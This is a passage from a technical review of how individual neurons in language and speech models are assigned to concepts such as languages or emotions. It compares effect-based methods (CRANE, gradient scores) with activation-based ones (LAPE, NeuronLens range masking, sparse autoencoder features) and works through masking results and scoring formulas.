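The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the neuron's activation goes to zero. For J it gives −0.24 on anger, where the true change is −0.15, and +0.08 on sadness, which is about right. Keeping the sign of the effect matters more than this error. If the researcher ranks neurons by the absolute size of the effect, J is assigned to anger again, because deactivating it changes the loss more on anger clips than on sadness clips.

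Measuring neurons one at a time also misses neurons that can replace each other. If either of two neurons is sufficient for the same function, removing one has no effect, so neither would get a label, even though removing both may have a large effect.

Effect-based and activation-based scores also sometimes disagree about which concepts have their own neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared neurons for Chinese and English in several models. Using gradient times activation, it reliably found selective neurons only for Chinese, but the asymmetry reversed under a different score. The paper concludes only that most models have some locatable language-specific structure, and that the details depend on the importance measure used.

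### CRANE

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, propose to define a language's neurons as those the model needs for that language. They look for such neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, for English, Chinese and Vietnamese, in four steps:

1. **Attribute.** They run the model on text in each language and use layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the output score among the neurons. The method works backwards from the output and shares out each layer's total among the parts of the layer before it, so that the total stays the same. Adding up a neuron's relevance over the tokens of a sample gives one number per sample.
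2. **Score.** For each neuron and language, they compute the *kurtosis* of these numbers, which is high when a few samples have values far from the average.
3. **Select.** They rescale the kurtosis values within each layer. A language's set contains neurons with a high value for that language, and the clearest candidates have low values for the other two.
4. **Mask.** They set the selected neurons to zero and test the model in all three languages.

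Kurtosis is an odd choice for finding neurons that a language needs. Its formula is

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $R$ is the neuron's relevance, $\mu$ its average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Multiplying every relevance value by 0.001 leaves the kurtosis unchanged, just as scaling a firing profile leaves its entropy unchanged. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese sample in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron that contributes a great deal to every Vietnamese sample, with small bell-shaped variation, has a kurtosis of 3. The second neuron seems more necessary for Vietnamese, but the first ranks far higher. The relevance values therefore contain information about effects, but the score throws much of it away, and the masking step has to show whether the selection worked.

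#### The LangSpec-F1 measure

Le and Li summarise each mask with a score from 0 to 1. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the drop in accuracy on the mask's own language, $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest drop on any other language and $S_\ell$ the original accuracy on the mask's language. They count any improvement as a drop of zero. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \Delta_{\max}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

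The Vietnamese mask lowers accuracy on Vietnamese by 14.9 points, from 37.2%, and on English, the worse affected of the other two languages, by 10.6 points. Its precision is 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58, its recall is 14.9/37.2 = 0.40, and its score is 0.47. A mask with a precision below 0.5 harms some other language more than its own, but its score can still be fairly high if its recall is high enough.

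The next table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on MMLU for English, C-Eval for Chinese and Belebele for Vietnamese. Each random mask is the same size as the CRANE mask for that language.

| Method | Mask | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE | English | −11.0 | −6.7 | −9.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE | Vietnamese | −10.6 | −6.5 | −14.9 | 0.475 |
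| CRANE | Chinese | −2.1 | −1.6 | −3.8 | 0.078 |
| LAPE | English | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE | Vietnamese | −0.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 | 0.000 |
| LAPE | Chinese | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0.034 |
| Random | English | −3.3 | −2.9 | −0.4 | 0.127 |
| Random | Vietnamese | −0.9 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.060 |
| Random | Chinese | −2.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 | 0.153 |

CRANE's English and Vietnamese masks have much larger effects than LAPE's. For Chinese, however, the random mask scores 0.153 and CRANE 0.078, which contradicts Le and Li's claim that CRANE scores higher than both LAPE and random masks in every setting. CRANE's "Chinese" mask also harms Vietnamese more than twice as much as Chinese.

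The English mask is also less specific than it appears from its score. All three tests have four answer options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. The unmodified model is 20.8 points above guessing in English but only 12.2 in Vietnamese and 9.7 in Chinese. The English mask removes 53% of this margin in English, 75% in Vietnamese and 69% in Chinese. The Vietnamese mask is more specific, removing the whole margin in Vietnamese, about two thirds in Chinese and half in English.

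The type of test may explain much of the difference between LAPE's near-zero effects and the damage that Tang and colleagues found in the same family of models. Tang and colleagues tested text prediction and open questions, whereas in a multiple-choice test the model has to understand the language but only has to choose a letter. A neuron that helps to produce Vietnamese words could matter a lot for open questions and hardly at all for multiple-choice ones. A claim about which concept a neuron affects is therefore incomplete unless it also names the task.

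This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Le and Li also asked open questions, and LAPE did badly on those too. Deactivating its Chinese mask raised the score for Chinese answers from 2.37 to 2.67 out of 10. CRANE did better for English and Chinese, but its Vietnamese mask lowered the English and Chinese scores more than the Vietnamese one. The unmodified model's Vietnamese score was only 1.93 on a scale that starts at 1, so it had little room to fall.

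### Selecting and testing neurons with the same effect

Assigning neurons by effect creates a risk of circular reasoning. Suppose that 100,000 neurons have no effect on anger, but each measured effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The 0.5% of neurons with the largest measured effects will average about 2.9 units. If a researcher builds an anger mask from these neurons and estimates its effect from the same clips, the mask will seem to work, even though their average measured effect on new clips would be close to zero.

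The standard solution is to select neurons on one set of inputs and test them on another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* measured effects on 44 held-out sentences per language and resampled those sentences to get confidence intervals. The two sets should come from different speakers or documents, not just different clips or sentences. Otherwise, a neuron that matters only for one speaker can pass both selection and testing.

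In a harder transfer test, Le and Li found neurons in the base version of LLaMA-2 7B and masked the same ones in the chat version, which has had further training. The Vietnamese mask still lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 12 points, compared with 2.9 for English and 2.2 for Chinese, a more specific effect than in the original model. The English result was much weaker. On open questions, the English mask lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8 points and the English score by only 2.0.

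Held-out data controls for chance, but a second kind of circularity remains. If anger neurons are defined as those whose removal lowers accuracy on anger, then masking a set of them should lower that accuracy, and we learn little about what the neurons do by confirming it. A stronger test measures an outcome that played no part in the selection. For example, a researcher could select neurons because deactivating them harms anger recognition, then test whether they can be used to steer speech generation.

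Activation-based assignment has an advantage here because a firing profile contains no information about the model's answers, so the selection does not itself produce a large self–cross gap. A successful prediction therefore links the concept a neuron prefers to the concept it affects, which could have been unrelated.

### Ranges of activation instead of whole neurons

Other researchers object to giving a neuron a single label, whether the label is based on what activates the neuron or on what the neuron affects. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found a unit that responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also responded, at lower levels, to dog-like animals. Lower activations also contribute to a unit's effect on the network's predictions. The 0.2% of images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, while the top half accounted for 77%. Oikarinen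 and Weng describe each neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, which can include both those that activate it strongly and those that activate it less.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, go further and assign parts of a neuron's activation range to different concepts. Their method, NeuronLens, works like this:

```
for each concept c and each neuron n selected for c:
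    mu, sigma = mean and standard deviation of n's values on c
    range[n][c] = from mu - 2.5*sigma to mu + 2.5*sigma

to suppress concept c while the model runs:
    for each neuron n selected for c:
        if n's value lies inside range[n][c]:
            set it to zero
```

For a bell-shaped distribution, the range covers almost 99% of the neuron's values on the concept. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the vector passed between layers near the end of the model, and the values of these coordinates are roughly bell-shaped in distribution. SiLU gate values never fall far below zero, so their distributions are likely to be lopsided, and a symmetric range may suit them less well.

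Haider and colleagues compared range masking with setting the same neurons to zero entirely. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Whole neuron: target, others | Range only: target, others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1, −15.5 | −84.9, −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5, −10.3 | −73.7, −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | −93.4, −66.0 | −93.5, −48.4 |
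| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | −79.5, −69.6 | −79.7, −59.4 |

Masking only the range harms the target nearly as much as masking whole neurons does, and it harms everything else less. It also does less damage to ordinary text prediction. With the emotion masks in Llama, masking the range raised perplexity from 7.0 to 8.1, while masking whole neurons raised it to 11.6.

The result for emotions in Llama is still poor, because accuracy on the other emotions falls from 82% to about 23%. Part of the reason is that the masks are large. They contain the top 30% of the layer's neurons by average absolute activation, a ranking that favours neurons that are active on everything. The ranges also overlap a lot. Haider and colleagues measured the overlap between emotions for each neuron in Llama and found that it was above 75% in 42% of comparisons and below 25% in only 4%.

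It takes a large separation before a range of this width protects another concept. If a neuron's values on anger and joy have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the share of joy values inside the anger range is:

| Distance between the two means | Joy values inside the anger range |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 93% |
| 2 standard deviations | 69% |
| 3 standard deviations | 31% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.6% |

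Neuron D fires almost equally on anger and joy, so the researcher has to decide which concept to assign it to. When an activation value falls inside both concepts' ranges, the researcher has to make the same decision for that value. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't completely separate overlapping concepts. The method also doesn't help with neuron J, because the range shows which activation values are typical of anger, and those are the values at which J raises the sadness score.

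### Do sparse autoencoder features make assignment easier?

Researchers can also avoid neurons with several roles by choosing units other than neurons. They train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), on a model's activation vectors. The SAE rewrites each vector as a combination of a few *features* from a much larger set, and researchers hope that each feature will respond to one thing.

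Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE features with ordinary hidden-state coordinates, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. For each unit they measured how far apart its activation distributions are for different concepts, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). They then tried to suppress one concept at a time, either by setting the selected units to zero or by a partial method called APP. For an activation value $x$, APP estimates the probability that it came from the target concept,

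$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_{c'} f_{c'}(x)},$$

where $f_c(x)$ is how common the value is on concept $c$, and multiplies the activation by $1-\pi_c(x)$. A value three times as common on anger as on joy, and absent elsewhere, has a probability of 0.75, so APP keeps a quarter of it. Like range masking, APP leaves values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's mean alone.

Here are results for three of their five datasets, using the larger of two SAE sizes (about 65,000 features). Gaps are in percentage points, and more negative means more specific.

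| Dataset | Separability: neurons, SAE | Gap with APP: neurons, SAE | Gap with full masking: neurons, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34, 0.60 | −22.4, −30.2 | −11.5, 0.0 |
| News topics | 0.37, 0.71 | −34.7, −60.1 | −9.6, −60.2 |
| Emotions | 0.32, 0.45 | −5.1, −23.1 | −3.8, −12.0 |

The features are more separable everywhere, though the improvement is smallest for emotions. Some of the improvement could come from the scoring rule, which gives a unit a perfect 1 if all its activations come from one concept, even if it fires on only one input.

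APP was more specific with SAE features than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons across datasets, measures and versions of the SAE. With full masking, SAE features were more specific in only 19 of 40. The zero for parts of speech comes from masks that lowered accuracy by 68 points on both the target and everything else. Few SAE features are active at once, so a large mask may remove nearly all the active ones, whatever their labels.

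Using SAE features can also worsen the model's predictions more than using ordinary neurons. In a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, suppressing an emotion with APP raised perplexity by 1.3 with SAE features and by only 0.03 with ordinary neurons, and the gap was no better with SAE features.

Cleaner units should produce fewer near ties, so fewer argmax assignments would be arbitrary. They still need an assignment rule, because the separability score, like entropy, is a single number per unit that doesn't name a concept. Even a feature that fires only on anger could have the same effect on the answer as J.

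### The case for activation-based assignment

Firing probabilities remain attractive partly because they require only forward passes, while a gradient also requires a backward pass, which roughly triples the computation and takes much more memory. For a model that fits comfortably on the available hardware, the extra computation alone isn't a decisive reason to avoid gradients. A bigger practical advantage of firing probabilities is that the researcher doesn't have to choose an output to explain. The score of the correct answer is a natural choice for a multiple-choice question, but for angry speech, it isn't obvious which of thousands of generated sound tokens carry the anger.

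Activation-based masks can also have very specific effects. Besides the maths test, Armstrong and colleagues measured how much each mask harmed text prediction, after subtracting the harm from random masks. Loss on a mask's own category rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, while the average change on other categories was between −0.06 and +0.01. These effects are far more specific to the targeted category than CRANE's, even though the method uses no information about effects to select neurons.

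The four categories are unusually easy to separate, since English, Spanish, Chinese and code have different words or symbols and the texts came from different collections. When Armstrong and colleagues tried four school and university subject areas, all in English, no neuron had more than 60% of its activity in one area. They describe the resulting matrices as flat. The average damage was 0.12 to 0.18 on a mask's own subject and 0.03 to 0.08 on the others, apparently as fractions of all answers. If so, the masks were still somewhat selective, with a gap of several percentage points, though less so than for the languages.

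A mask may also fail because the activation score is poor, even if activation data could identify the right neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, deactivating LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage to English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared whole distributions of gate values and found English neurons whose replacement raised the loss on English by 1.47 nats on Wikipedia text and 1.87 on FLORES, a separate collection of translated sentences. The form of the label also matters. Masks for Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by at most 0.33 nats with any of the three methods the paper compared, while the group of neurons labelled "Chinese and Japanese" raised the loss by 1.24 nats for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese.

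A researcher can also combine the two kinds of evidence, using firing probabilities to choose a few thousand candidates for each emotion, then gradients on half of the clips to remove neurons like J, whose deactivation would help the emotion they are labeled with. Trimming the original and filtered masks to the same size and testing both on the other half of the clips would show how much harm such neurons were doing.
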